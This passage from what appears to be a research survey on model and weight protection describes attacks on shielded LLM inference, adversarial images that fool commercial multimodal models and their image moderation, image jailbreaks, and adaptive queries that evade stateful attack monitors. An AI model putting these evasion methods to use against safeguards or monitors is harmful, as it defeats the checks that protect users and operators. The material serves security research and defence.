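Partial shielding is harder for language models because they are so large. Many recent designs keep only light calculations in the enclave and send the heavy matrix multiplications to an ordinary graphics processor, which the attacker can read. The enclave protects the weights by disguising them before they reach the processor and then correcting the results.

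Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that seven published designs disguise each weight matrix using only four operations. The enclave can reorder the matrix's columns, multiply each column by a secret number, change a small share of the entries, or add a matrix with a simple repeating structure (one of low rank). Written together, these turn a weight matrix W into

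(W + S + L) D Π

where S changes the scattered entries, L is the low-rank matrix, D rescales the columns and Π reorders them. Every combination of the four operations can be written in this form, so an attack that defeats it threatens all seven designs.

Zhou and colleagues found such an attack. A column of weights is a list of numbers, and the pattern in that list stays the same when the enclave moves the column or multiplies every number in it by the same factor. The other two operations change only part of the pattern. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so each disguised column still resembles its original in the public model, and the attacker can match them.

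They measured only theft, and they tested the attack on four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. The attacker had the public base model and enough queries to collect up to 1% as much data as the owner had used for training. With these resources, the attacker could build a copy that was 62.5% accurate on average without any access to the weights, and 91.1% accurate with full access. Against the five published designs they tested and the strongest combination of all four operations, the average was between 90.0% and 90.6%, so the disguises made almost no difference.

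Several of the designs change the disguise every few rounds, much like a moving-target defence on a grid. But the underlying weights stay the same, so the attacker collects several differently disguised versions of the same matrix. The attack on the combined disguise used these versions to separate the weights from what the enclave had added.

Zhou and colleagues then proposed a stronger disguise that mixes columns and rows together. Stolen copies were now 62.2% accurate on average, about the same as copies made without the disguised weights (the black-box level). But they tested it only with the attack they had designed for the older disguises, and they don't claim that it would withstand others. The average also slightly overstates the protection, because in some cases the copy was much worse than the black-box one, and a sensible thief would then ignore the disguised weights. Counting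 those cases as equal to the black-box result raises the average from 1.00 to about 1.06 times the black-box level. For one model and task, the disguised weights still helped considerably, producing a copy that was 67% accurate instead of 51%.

### Secret noise that the enclave reuses

An attack doesn't always require a public base model. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, studied designs in which the enclave adds secret random noise to the data it sends to the graphics processor and later subtracts the noise's effect from the result. Using new noise each time would be very secure, but calculating its effect requires the same large multiplication that the design is meant to spare the enclave. An 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model took 187 seconds to begin answering a short prompt with new noise, compared with 3.6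 seconds with noise prepared in advance.

The faster method stores a few random vectors, ten in the main experiments, and generates noise by mixing them in new proportions each time. With ten vectors, the noise always lies in the same ten-dimensional space. An attacker who records enough of it can identify that space and filter the noise out. A blind attack on a power grid works in much the same way.

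In a simulation, Saini and colleagues took about 6 minutes to recover the secrets of one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model and about 101 minutes for one layer of a 405-billion-parameter model. The rebuilt 8-billion-parameter model scored exactly the same as the original on a test of school mathematics. It ran about 13 times faster than the protected version because it no longer needed the enclave. The attack time grew only in proportion to the number of random vectors stored.

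The simulated design was a variant of a published one, TransLinkGuard. Saini and colleagues argue that developers would have to use noise prepared in advance to make such a system fast enough, but their attack doesn't apply to a version that generates new noise each time. A developer could also avoid the problem by running the whole model on a graphics processor with its own enclave. The attacker could then only send queries, unless the enclave itself leaked. Li and colleagues put the price of one such processor, the Nvidia H100, at about $30,000 in June 2024, compared with less than $2,000 for a consumer card.

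Saini and colleagues also measured the integrity of the calculations, which is a separate goal from preventing theft. Someone who controls the graphics processor could change the model's answers by returning false results to the enclave. To catch this, SOTER and another design, TSQP, mix test inputs with the real data. The enclave already has the correct results for the tests and raises an alarm if the processor returns anything else. An attacker who can't tell which inputs are tests risks detection with every false result.

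These tests are the closest match to a grid's residual test in the partial-shielding experiments, because the attacker has to change the output and still pass a check. They failed for the same reason as the secret noise. The enclave builds each test from ten stored vectors, so all the tests lie in one small space, while real data vary much more widely. In the simulation, which used artificial data instead of a real model's internal values, an attacker with too few recordings to identify that space could not reliably pick out the tests. With enough recordings, the attacker could pick them out every time, answer them correctly and falsify everything else.

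## Experiments that add a secret key or a secret detector

A defender can add a secret to a model instead of hiding part of it. In a key-based defence, the defender publishes the design and hides only a short random number, the key, which changes how the model processes every input. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, and Carlini and colleagues accept such small, replaceable secrets as long as queries don't reveal them. Cryptographers have proved that keys can protect exact-match filters and some artificial tasks, but the evidence for image classifiers comes from experiments.

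### Scrambling every image with a key

*Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) proposes scrambling images with a secret key. The defender cuts each image into square blocks and rearranges the numbers in every block in the same secret order, which a random number generator derives from the key. A block of 4 by 4 pixels contains 48 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The defender trains the classifier only on scrambled images and later scrambles every incoming image with the same key. The blocks stay in place, so the classifier can still recognise larger shapes.

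An attacker may know the weights, the training data and the method. But without the key, they can't tell which of the 48 positions each pixel value ends up in, so they can't directly calculate how changing a pixel would change the answer. There are 48! possible orders, or about 10⁶¹.

Scrambling makes the classifier less accurate, especially with large blocks. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), AprilPyone and Kiya measured this loss on CIFAR-10. An ordinary classifier was right 95.5% of the time. Classifiers trained on scrambled images were right 94.5% of the time with 2-by-2 blocks, 91.8% with 4-by-4 blocks and 76.2% with 16-by-16 blocks. An earlier scheme that rearranged the pixels of the whole image reached 65.2% on CIFAR-10 and about 10% on ImageNet.

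They also tried two other ways to use a key. In bit flipping, the key selects half of the positions in a block and the defender inverts the values there, so a brightness of 200 out of 255 becomes 55. In FFX encryption, the defender replaces the values at the selected positions with codes from a lookup table that depends on a separate password.

### Attackers who guess the key

AprilPyone and Kiya simulated attackers who knew everything except the key. The table shows their results for 4-by-4 blocks on CIFAR-10, where the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 levels. An attack's success rate is the share of images on which it turned a right answer into a wrong one. Against an unprotected classifier, the same basic attack always succeeded.

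| | Pixel shuffling | Bit flipping | FFX encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no attack | 91.8% | 93.4% | 92.3% |
| Success with a random key, checked on a batch of images | 4.5% | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| Success with a key improved step by step | 3.7% | 77.8% | 3.3% |
| Success when averaging gradients over 30 keys | 1.7% | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| Success with a substitute trained on another key | 5.1% | 1.5% | 6.4% |

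Some of these tests were easy for the defender to pass. In another version of the random search, the attacker could try up to 20,000 keys but stopped at the first one that let the classifier label one image correctly. With ten classes, a useless key would pass that check about one time in ten, so the search would usually end after a few guesses.

The FFX results are also hard to interpret. AprilPyone and Kiya let the attacker assume any password, reasoning that the choice doesn't matter. But a different password should produce a different lookup table, so the attacks may have failed partly because the attacker used the wrong table.

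### Why a huge number of keys is not enough

Bit flipping on 4-by-4 blocks has about 3.2 × 10¹³ possible keys, far too many to try one by one. The successful attacker started with a random pattern of inverted positions, swapped two entries at a time and kept each swap that made the classifier more accurate on a batch of images. The attacker went through all 1,128 possible pairs ten times, so the search took roughly 11,000 trials.

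This worked because a nearly correct pattern gives nearly correct answers, so the attacker can improve the guess a little at a time. Cryptographers design ciphers so that a key with one wrong digit is as useless as any other wrong key. That property is hard to achieve in an image classifier, because it has to tolerate imperfect inputs.

Protection can be worse even when there are more possible keys. The next table shows AprilPyone and Kiya's results for bit flipping with different block sizes, against an attacker who used a wrong key. The numbers of possible keys are calculated from their formula.

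| Block size | Possible keys | Accuracy with no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 924 | 95.3% | 9.6% |
| 4 by 4 | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 93.4% | 4.6% |
| 8 by 8 | 3.6 × 10⁵⁶ | 91.5% | 84.3% |
| 16 by 16 | 4.5 × 10²²⁹ | 92.7% | 99.0% |

With the largest blocks, the attacker could pick almost any key, even one the defender hadn't chosen, and still succeed. Classifiers trained with different keys must therefore have had nearly the same weaknesses. A defender needs keys that produce classifiers with different weaknesses, and the number of keys doesn't show whether they do. With the smallest blocks, there were only 924 keys, so the attacker could have tried them all.

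Image encryption for privacy has a similar problem, because an attacker can try to undo it without finding the key. *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that cuts a 1,024 by 768 pixel photograph into 3,072 blocks, then shuffles, rotates and recolours them. The number of possible keys has more than 15,000 digits. But neighbouring blocks of a photograph match at their edges, so an attacker can try to reassemble it with jigsaw-solving software. According to the paper, this becomes difficult when there are many small blocks with little colour information.

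### Getting around the key

Pixel shuffling withstood the step-by-step search, but a later attack defeated it without trying to find the key. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) devised that attack in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* for attackers who have the classifier's weights and training data.

An attacker can use labelled pictures to work out the key. Suppose a block has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the classifier computes 3u₁ − u₂ and answers "cat" if the result is above zero. The key determines whether (u₁, u₂) is (x₁, x₂) or (x₂, x₁). In a picture that the attacker knows shows a cat, x₁ is 10 and x₂ is 2, so the score is 28 without a swap and −4 with one. Since the classifier is usually right, the defender probably doesn't swap the numbers. Recorded meter readings reveal a power grid's loop equations in much the same way.

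A 4-by-4 block has 48 numbers, which can be arranged in too many orders to compare. But rearranging numbers is a special case of multiplying them by a matrix, so the attacker can replace the secret order with an adjustable matrix and leave the classifier's weights unchanged. A full matrix has 48 × 48 = 2,304 entries, which is very few for a neural network. The attacker trains the matrix until the classifier labels known pictures correctly, and can then calculate gradients through the matrix and the classifier together.

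Rusu and colleagues trained their own classifier with pixel shuffling, and it was 97% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Their attack reduced its accuracy to zero. The defence had looked much stronger against earlier attacks prepared on other models, which left 69% of answers correct when the team limited the overall size of the change to an image instead of the change to each pixel value.

The attacker needed only the combined effect of the key and the classifier, as with PELTA's hidden first layers. A defender could block this attack by hiding the weights too, but the key was supposed to keep the classifier safe even after someone stole the weights.

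Rusu and colleagues also proposed their own key-based defence, LINAC, which scrambles images in a more complicated way. For each image, the defender trains a small network to output the colour at any pixel position, and stops training before the network reproduces the image exactly. The classifier then receives 256 internal values from that network at each pixel, instead of the three colour values. A 64-bit key determines the small network's starting weights and the order in which it is trained on the pixels.

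With the right key, the classifier was 93% accurate. With 100,000 wrong keys, it averaged about 30%, and the best reached 57%. Part of that 57% was luck, because the researchers tried each key on only 100 images. They then tested increasingly effective attacks, again changing each value by up to 8 levels:

| How the attacker prepared the adversarial examples | Answers still correct |
|---|---|
| On an ordinary, undefended classifier | 81.9% |
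| On ten LINAC classifiers with other keys | 75.6% |
| On ten classifiers with a simplified form of LINAC | 51.2% |
| On one classifier trained to resist adversarial examples | 39.2% |
| On all 23 of these and similar classifiers | 37.0% |
| With a trained stand-in for the secret step | 35.3% |

LINAC held up better than pixel shuffling, perhaps because its boundaries between classes are more irregular and so harder to imitate. But its measured robustness was more than twice as high in the first test as in the last, and a better stand-in might reduce the figure further. An attacker could also combine the last two methods, which the table treats separately. Rusu and colleagues do not claim that the classifier is robust.

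A defender may do as well without a secret. AprilPyone and Kiya measured 46.4% accuracy under attack for a classifier trained on adversarial examples, though with a less thorough set of attacks. That classifier was less accurate on ordinary images, at 83.8%. LINAC roughly doubles the computation needed to classify an image.

Neither group tested an attacker who sees the classifier's answers to images scrambled with the right key. Anyone who uses a public image-recognition service would see such answers, because the operator applies the key to every upload. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about query attacks on such a service.

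### A different key for every device

Keys might be more useful where a company installs a classifier on many devices. If every phone or car runs the same model, an adversarial example that fools one will fool them all. MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, proposed giving each device its own key and a model trained for that key. Someone who took a device apart could then attack that device, but ideally not the others.

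The target model was a public vision transformer, fine-tuned on ImageNet pictures whose pixels had been shuffled with a secret key. The simulated attacker knew the method and had the public model and the training data, but not the key or the target's weights. The attacker fine-tuned a substitute with a different key, which is roughly what someone would get by extracting the model from another device.

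The result depended on how the defender had fine-tuned the model. The table compares full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, with LoRA, which trains a small add-on with about 1.6% as many weights. The attacker could change each value by up to 4 levels.

| Block size | Full: no attack | Full: attacked | LoRA: no attack | LoRA: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 83.4% | 81.5% | 81.1% | 51.6% |
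| 8 by 8 | 82.6% | 80.7% | 79.9% | 7.6% |
| 16 by 16 | 82.0% | 79.6% | 79.7% | 0.7% |

Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy only slightly from the 85.1% that the public model scored without a key. But each key took about 60 processor-hours (15 hours on four processors), compared with 20 for LoRA. Replacing a leaked key means repeating that training. LoRA's shorter training would make frequent replacement practical, but LoRA failed.

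MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that with LoRA, the transformer's first step doesn't fully capture the scrambling. Another weakness is that training could cancel out the key completely in the first layer, because shuffling the numbers within one of the transformer's patches (here 16 by 16 pixels) has exactly the same effect as shuffling the weights that multiply them. The classifier would then respond to the original image just as an ordinary one does. The fully fine-tuned models evidently didn't end up that way, but nothing in the design prevents it.

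They also didn't test an attacker who has the target's weights but not its key. Rusu and colleagues had defeated pixel shuffling under those conditions a year earlier. Such an attacker is plausible if the device keeps its key in an enclave and its weights in ordinary memory.

In *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to guess at random on ordinary images and to answer correctly only after the defender adds a fixed pattern, called a trigger. They don't describe the trigger as a secret, but a defender could use it as a key. On CIFAR-10, undefended classifiers averaged 15.2% accuracy against seven kinds of transfer attack, while classifiers with a trigger adjusted during training averaged 83.9%.

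The defence was weaker when the attacker trained substitutes in the same way. Four of those attacks then left 62% of answers correct, down from about 83%. Each classifier gets its trigger from its own training, so the attacker needed to know the method but not the defender's trigger. This fits what Fenaux and colleagues found about matching defences. Here secrecy about the method seems to have protected the classifier more than secrecy about the trigger would, the reverse of what Kerckhoffs's principle recommends.

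### Detectors with hidden parameters

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and hide the details of a detector for adversarial examples. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods against attackers who knew all, some or none of the detector's details, and reported bypassing all ten. Shumailov and colleagues have worked on detectors that differ between deployments, so that an input designed to evade one might not evade another.

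Others vary the model itself. Song, Yan and Tan applied moving-target defence to neural networks for visual sensing, and Tan has also worked on the version for power grids. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) combined the two in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*. In their simulations, a stealthy attack has to pass both the control centre's usual residual test and a neural network trained to recognise false-data injection.

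An attacker who knows H and the network's weights can search the attacks of the form Hc for one that the network labels as normal. Having to evade the network limits the attacker somewhat, because hiding a large error may mean changing the intended attack or making it smaller.

The defence replaces the single network with a pool of ten copies of a base network. The operator randomly changes each weight in each copy by up to 10%, then retrains each copy on false readings of a different typical size. Some copies also train on adversarial examples. The ten vote on each set of readings, and the operator replaces the whole pool from time to time. In the 14-bus system, a pool with six adversarially trained members detected 94.2% of attacks designed to fool the base network.

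Chen and colleagues also combined the pool with changes to line reactances. The table shows the share of adversarial attacks that each defence detected.

| Defence | 14 buses | 30 buses | 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed defences, including adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random changes to one network's weights | 88.0% | 91.8% | 79.8% |
| fMTD, an earlier method using several networks | 84.4% | 72.3% | 91.5% |
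| Small reactance changes alone | 9% | 2% | 5% |
| Pool of networks with small reactance changes | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

In the 14-bus system, large enough reactance changes could also detect over 99% of the attacks on their own, but they raised the cost of generating power by 1.6%. With the pool, smaller changes detected as many attacks and raised the cost by only 0.1%. Building the pool took about 26 minutes, and the operator could do this before changing the reactances.

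The fixed defences scored zero because the simulated attacker knew their current weights. In the tests of the pool, the attacker knew only the base network and, when the reactances had changed, their old values. The results therefore show that keeping the current weights and reactances secret helps, but not that a changing pool is harder to fool than a single network whose weights are equally secret.

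The attack was also a weak test of whether evasion carries over from one network to another. It searched for the smallest change that would fool the base network, and a slightly different network can easily resist a change that barely works. An attacker who made a larger change might fool more of the pool.

Chen and colleagues expect regular replacement to stop attackers from learning about the current pool. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) extends that idea to line reactances by giving operators different changes to choose from, so that they needn't repeat the same one. But an attacker could use the published method to build another pool and prepare attacks on it, without learning anything about the current one. Chen and colleagues did not test the equivalent attack, with a substitute trained on another key, which defeated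 the LoRA image classifiers.

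## Experiments with only queries or a substitute model

A company that offers an AI model only over the internet can hide all its weights, layers and keys. An attacker can still prepare a transfer attack on a substitute model, or use the target's answers to guide a query attack. Researchers have measured how much effort both attacks take, mostly on image classifiers.

### A substitute trained on the target's answers

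Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) ran the first practical test of this kind in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits to MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers automatically and kept them on its own servers. The resulting classifier was 95% accurate. It returned only a label for each image, and the researchers never saw its weights or architecture.

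They drew 100 digits on a laptop's trackpad, asked MetaMind's classifier to label them, and then generated and submitted variations until they had 6,400 labelled images. A substitute trained on these images labelled only 67% of ordinary digits correctly. Even so, 78.7% of the adversarial examples made with it fooled MetaMind's classifier. A second substitute, which started from 150 digits in a standard collection, raised this to 84.2%. The researchers also trained classifiers on Amazon's and Google's services. Using simpler substitutes and 800 queries each, they fooled the Amazon classifier 96.2% of the time and the Google classifier 88.9% of the time.

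These attacks changed the images a lot. On MetaMind's digits, each pixel could change by 30% of the brightness range, about ten times the limit of 8 levels in 255 common in later work. People can still read a digit after such a change, but attacks transfer less often under a tighter limit. When Papernot and colleagues attacked a classifier of their own, 85% of the adversarial examples transferred with a limit of 50% and 22% with a limit of 25%.

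Papernot and colleagues tested substitutes with nine architectures, and 43% to 76% of the adversarial examples transferred to the target. The best substitute had the same architecture as the target, so these results only partly support their conclusion that the substitute's architecture matters little. Hiding the target's architecture made the attack less reliable but didn't stop it. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that a neural network or a simple linear classifier could serve as a substitute for every type of model it examined except decision trees.

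### Commercial models that read images

Transfer attacks now work against much larger models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that a model would describe a different scene that they had chosen. They prepared the images using three public models that match pictures with captions, without querying the target models. They counted an attack as successful if a language model judged the target's description of the altered photograph similar enough to the target's description of the chosen scene.

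The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, with rates of 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. Two attacks published in 2025 succeeded 36.2% and 44.0% of the time on the same models. All three attacks used the same public substitutes, so the improvement came entirely from using them better. Keeping a model's weights secret can therefore come to protect it less, even if nobody leaks anything.

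Here too, the attack succeeded more often when it could change the image more. On six of the models, the average success rate was 81.4% when each pixel value could change by up to 16 levels out of 255, and 47.7% when the limit was 8. Asking a model to reason for longer was not a reliable defence. With GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% of the time with high reasoning.

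Nie and colleagues also tested models as image moderators. This test is closer to a stealthy attack because the image has to pass a check. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of unsafe images before the researchers altered them and 9.1% afterwards. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

An attacker may not need to prepare each image separately. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes a single pattern for each chosen scene that works when added to many different images. On images not used to prepare the pattern, it succeeded 61.7% of the time against GPT-4o and 56.7% against Gemini 2.0.

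### How similar the substitute has to be

Some attacks hardly transfer between models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) looked for images that would make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They used more than 40 open models that take both images and text. Every image worked on the model it was prepared on but had little or no effect on the others, even when two models shared the same image-reading component or language model. Images prepared on eight models at once worked on all eight but still failed on the rest.

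The researchers then tried targets that were closer and closer to the substitute. They used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to score how harmful and useful the answers were:

- When the two models started from identical weights and the target had some extra training data, the score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. On the substitute itself it was about 87.5%.
- When the target was a later version of the substitute, trained for three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack.
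- When the two models started from identical weights but one had an additional training stage, the attack did not transfer.
- When the attacker used eight close relatives of the target together, the attack worked almost as well as a direct one, except on the target with the additional stage.

An attacker would therefore need several near-copies of the target, which the maker of a closed model has little reason to publish. But Schaeffer and colleagues don't precisely define "highly similar", so a defender can't calculate how different a model has to be.

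These failures are consistent with the successes of Nie and colleagues because the two attacks had different aims. Nie and colleagues made models misread a picture, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues tried to change which requests models would answer. The second kind of attack may depend more on each model's internal coordinates, which would explain why it transfers poorly, though neither experiment tested this. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they have not shown such transfer to be impossible, and the rapid improvement in attacks that make models misread pictures is a reason to take that caution seriously.

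They cite earlier work in which prompts prepared on open models, with no access to the targets' internals, also bypassed the safeguards of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard against harmful text requests. They note that a later study questions this finding.

For ordinary image classifiers, similar architecture doesn't reliably predict whether an attack developed on one model will work on another. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of 59 attack methods, examined all 144 pairings of 12 networks from four families. Attacks transferred to a significant degree within every family, but transfer between families was irregular. For example, it was high between ConvNeXt, a convolutional design, and Swin, a transformer. Similarity between the two models' adversarial examples was a better predictor, but an attacker can't measure that for a hidden model without querying it.

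How the developer trained the model seems to matter more, which fits Fenaux and colleagues' finding about matching defences. A defence built specifically against attacks that use public substitute models depends on the same effect.

### Training against public substitutes

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) proposed training a classifier on adversarial examples made using public models. They assumed that the attacker can download any public model for the task but can't train a new one or make many queries. They tested all 264 combinations of 24 public models and 11 attack methods. The table shows accuracy without an attack and under the most damaging combination.

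| Classifier | CIFAR-10: no attack | CIFAR-10: attacked | ImageNet: no attack | ImageNet: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Trained to resist white-box attacks | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

Hiding the weights protected the classifier only when it was also trained with PubDef. The best transfer attack reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to zero, even though its weights were secret. With secret weights, the PubDef classifier kept 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under transfer attack, but an attacker who knew the weights could reduce that to zero too.

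The training used only one attack method and four public models for CIFAR-10, or three for ImageNet. It still protected well against other combinations of attack and public model, which suggests that many transfer attacks exploit similar weaknesses. The choice of public models mattered. The researchers grouped them by training method and used one from each group. Leaving out the one trained to handle corrupted images, such as blurred ones, lowered accuracy under attack by 31.7 percentage points. Preparing an attack on four public models at once was no more effective than using the best single one.

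The main weakness is the assumption that attackers will use public substitute models. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough money could collect training data, or have the target label it, and train a private substitute. If Fenaux and colleagues' finding applies, a substitute trained with the PubDef method would work better than the public ones. Publishing such a classifier could then make others like it easier to attack.

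PubDef also offers little protection against query attacks. The CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy was 55.2% after an attack limited to 100 queries per image and 8.8% after 1,000 queries per image.

### How many queries an attack takes

The number of queries an attack takes depends on what the target returns. *Blacklight* (2020) distinguishes score-based attacks, which need the model's confidence in each label, from decision-based attacks, which need only the final label.

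Suppose a classifier is 80% confident that an image shows a cat, and 79% confident after the attacker brightens one pixel. The attacker learns that brightening the pixel helps. With only the label, the attacker would see "cat" both times and learn almost nothing. To learn more, the attacker has to work near the boundary between two labels, where a small change can alter the label. The attacker can locate the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between a picture of a cat and one of a dog, which takes about ten queries to get within a thousandth of the original distance. The attacker then has to find the boundary's orientation.

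Testing every pixel value separately would take more than 3,000 queries for a small colour image and more than 250,000 for a typical ImageNet image. Attackers have found methods that need far fewer. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (2019) compared four score-based attacks on ImageNet. The table shows the average number of queries needed for a first success, with the success rate in brackets.

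| Attack | Any wrong label | A chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 15,631 (90%) | 2.11 million (78%) |
| Query-limited | 4,785 (100%) | 34,128 (98%) |
| Bandits | 1,259 (94%) | Not tested |
| ZO-ADMM | 891 (98%) | 16,058 (97%) |

At one query a second, the attack that needs the fewest queries would take about 15 minutes to cause any error and four and a half hours to cause one the attacker chose. ZOO would need more than three weeks for a chosen error. The number of queries depends heavily on the attacker's goal, and newer methods can reduce it sharply.

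The benefit of hiding the scores is harder to estimate. *Back in Black* (2021) lists a decision-based attack on handwritten digits that needed 107 queries on average and a score-based one that needed 131. But the decision-based attack could change each pixel three times as much, which made its task easier. On ImageNet, the decision-based version of ZO-ADMM needed fewer queries than ZOO did with scores. A better attack method can therefore make up for the useful information an attacker loses when scores are hidden.

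The most efficient attacks combine queries with a substitute model. The substitute suggests promising changes, and the queries test and refine them. In *BlackboxBench*, these combined attacks performed best both when the target returned scores and when it returned only labels. Some images remained difficult for every method, and some decision-based attacks failed even after 10,000 queries, mainly because those images lay far from the decision boundary. A defender can't rely on these failures, since an attacker can often choose another image.

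Adding a little random noise to every input makes the answers less informative. Sitawarin and colleagues found that with enough noise, the PubDef classifier kept 79.8% accuracy after 1,000 score-based queries, compared with 8.8% without noise. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 96.1% to 88.9%. Most of the robustness came from the noise, since a classifier with no other defence kept 66.2% accuracy with the same amount.

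### Watching for suspicious queries

Most query attacks submit long series of nearly identical images, which a defender can look for. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of queries to detect when someone is building an adversarial example. Their monitor compared each image with earlier ones from the same account and banned the account if it had sent too many similar ones. An attacker could get around this by opening more accounts.

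*Blacklight* compares each image with earlier ones from all users and rejects it if it is too similar to any of them. The operator can clear the history once a day to limit memory use. *Blacklight* estimates that an attacker who waited for each clearing to continue would need about three years to complete even the fastest successful attack. In the paper's tests, the monitor stopped every attack, including those that slightly transformed each image to hide that the images were related.

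In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) adapted six query attacks to avoid detection and tested them against Blacklight and three other monitors. Against each monitor, the best adapted attack succeeded almost 100% of the time on several datasets, while earlier attacks had succeeded almost 0% of the time against the best monitor. The researchers explain that each rejection reveals something about which images the monitor treats as too similar, so an attacker can learn the monitor's secret by querying it. The attacks still worked after the researchers modified the monitors in several ways.

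Newer monitors have resisted those attacks. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports detecting six attacks adapted with Feng and colleagues' method within three queries on average, which reduced their success rate from at least 99% to zero. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) found that the adapted attacks succeeded against its monitor only by adding so much noise that the change was no longer subtle. But Feng and colleagues developed their method against older monitors, and Blacklight also looked secure until someone designed an attack for its weaknesses.

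Monitoring queries is harder for language models because an attacker can reword a request and spread attempts over many accounts, as *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) points out. For any type of model, monitoring also does little against a transfer attack that needs only one submission, so the operator still has to make the model resist attacks prepared on a substitute.

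### Which missing knowledge hurts the attacker most

"Black-box" describes attackers who may know very different things. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, separated four factors whose initials form the name of their FAIL model:

- Features: which parts of the input the attacker can see.
- Algorithm: what the attacker knows about the model's type, architecture and training method.
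- Instances: which training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which parts of the input the attacker can change.

They varied one factor at a time, using a network that reads handwritten digits and an attack meant to produce a chosen wrong answer. Each result comes from 100 attacks.

| What the attacker lacked | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Sight of a border 3 or 6 pixels wide | 3–7% |
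| The exact architecture | 10–20% |
| Some of the training data | 18–19% |
| Control over the outer 38% of the image | 80% |
| Control over the outer 59% of the image | 34% |
| Control over the outer 82% of the image | 4% |

Hiding features reduced the attacker's success most. An attacker who knew the model fully but couldn't change a 3-pixel border, which covers 38% of these images, succeeded as often as one with no restrictions. But an attacker who couldn't see a border of that width or more had to train a substitute model on the rest of the image, and the resulting attacks almost always failed on the real model.

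Much of the loss came from having to use a substitute. An attacker with 70% of the training data still lost more than three-quarters of the original success rate. The attackers would not have noticed this loss without querying the target, since their attacks worked on their own substitutes between 67% and 99% of the time.

Papernot and colleagues had much more success with substitutes, partly because they trained theirs on the target's outputs for carefully chosen images. Their attack on MetaMind also only had to cause some error, which is easier than causing a chosen one. Suciu and colleagues tested a single older attack on a small network, so their percentages are weak evidence about current models. Nie and colleagues' attack produced chosen errors in commercial models far more often. The ranking of the four factors may hold up better than the percentages, but it also needs testing with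 stronger attacks.

Suciu and colleagues also studied poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. Against a detector of malicious Android apps, an attacker who knew everything succeeded in 50% of cases, while one who knew only 20% or 60% of the detector's 545,333 features succeeded in at most 13%. Against an image classifier, hiding the border made much less difference to poisoning. The best choice of what to hide can therefore depend on the attack.

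Hidden features are practical only in some applications. A malware detector can use private information that the malware's author never sees, such as a program's reputation among the security company's customers. The user of an image classifier supplies the whole image, so the company running it can't hide part of the input. A grid operator is more like the security company, because an attacker may not have access to every meter.

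### Getting past two detectors in a power grid

Because an attack of the form Hc leaves the residual unchanged, some researchers have added neural networks that learn what normal readings look like. *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection* (2021) describes these networks as state of the art at detection but reports that they are vulnerable to adversarial examples. *LESSON* (2024) applies adversarial attacks to networks designed to locate the false data as well as detect it.

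An attacker then has to pass both tests. Chen and colleagues, whose pool of changing networks detected most such attacks, write the falsified readings as

z + a + δ

where z is the true readings, a = Hc is an ordinary stealthy attack and δ is an additional change meant to fool the network. The attacker looks for the smallest δ that makes the network label the readings as normal. But a δ chosen only for this purpose may set off the residual test. To be certain of leaving the residual unchanged, δ must also have the form Hc′, so that the whole attack is H(c + c′). It must also be zero at every meter the attacker can't alter.

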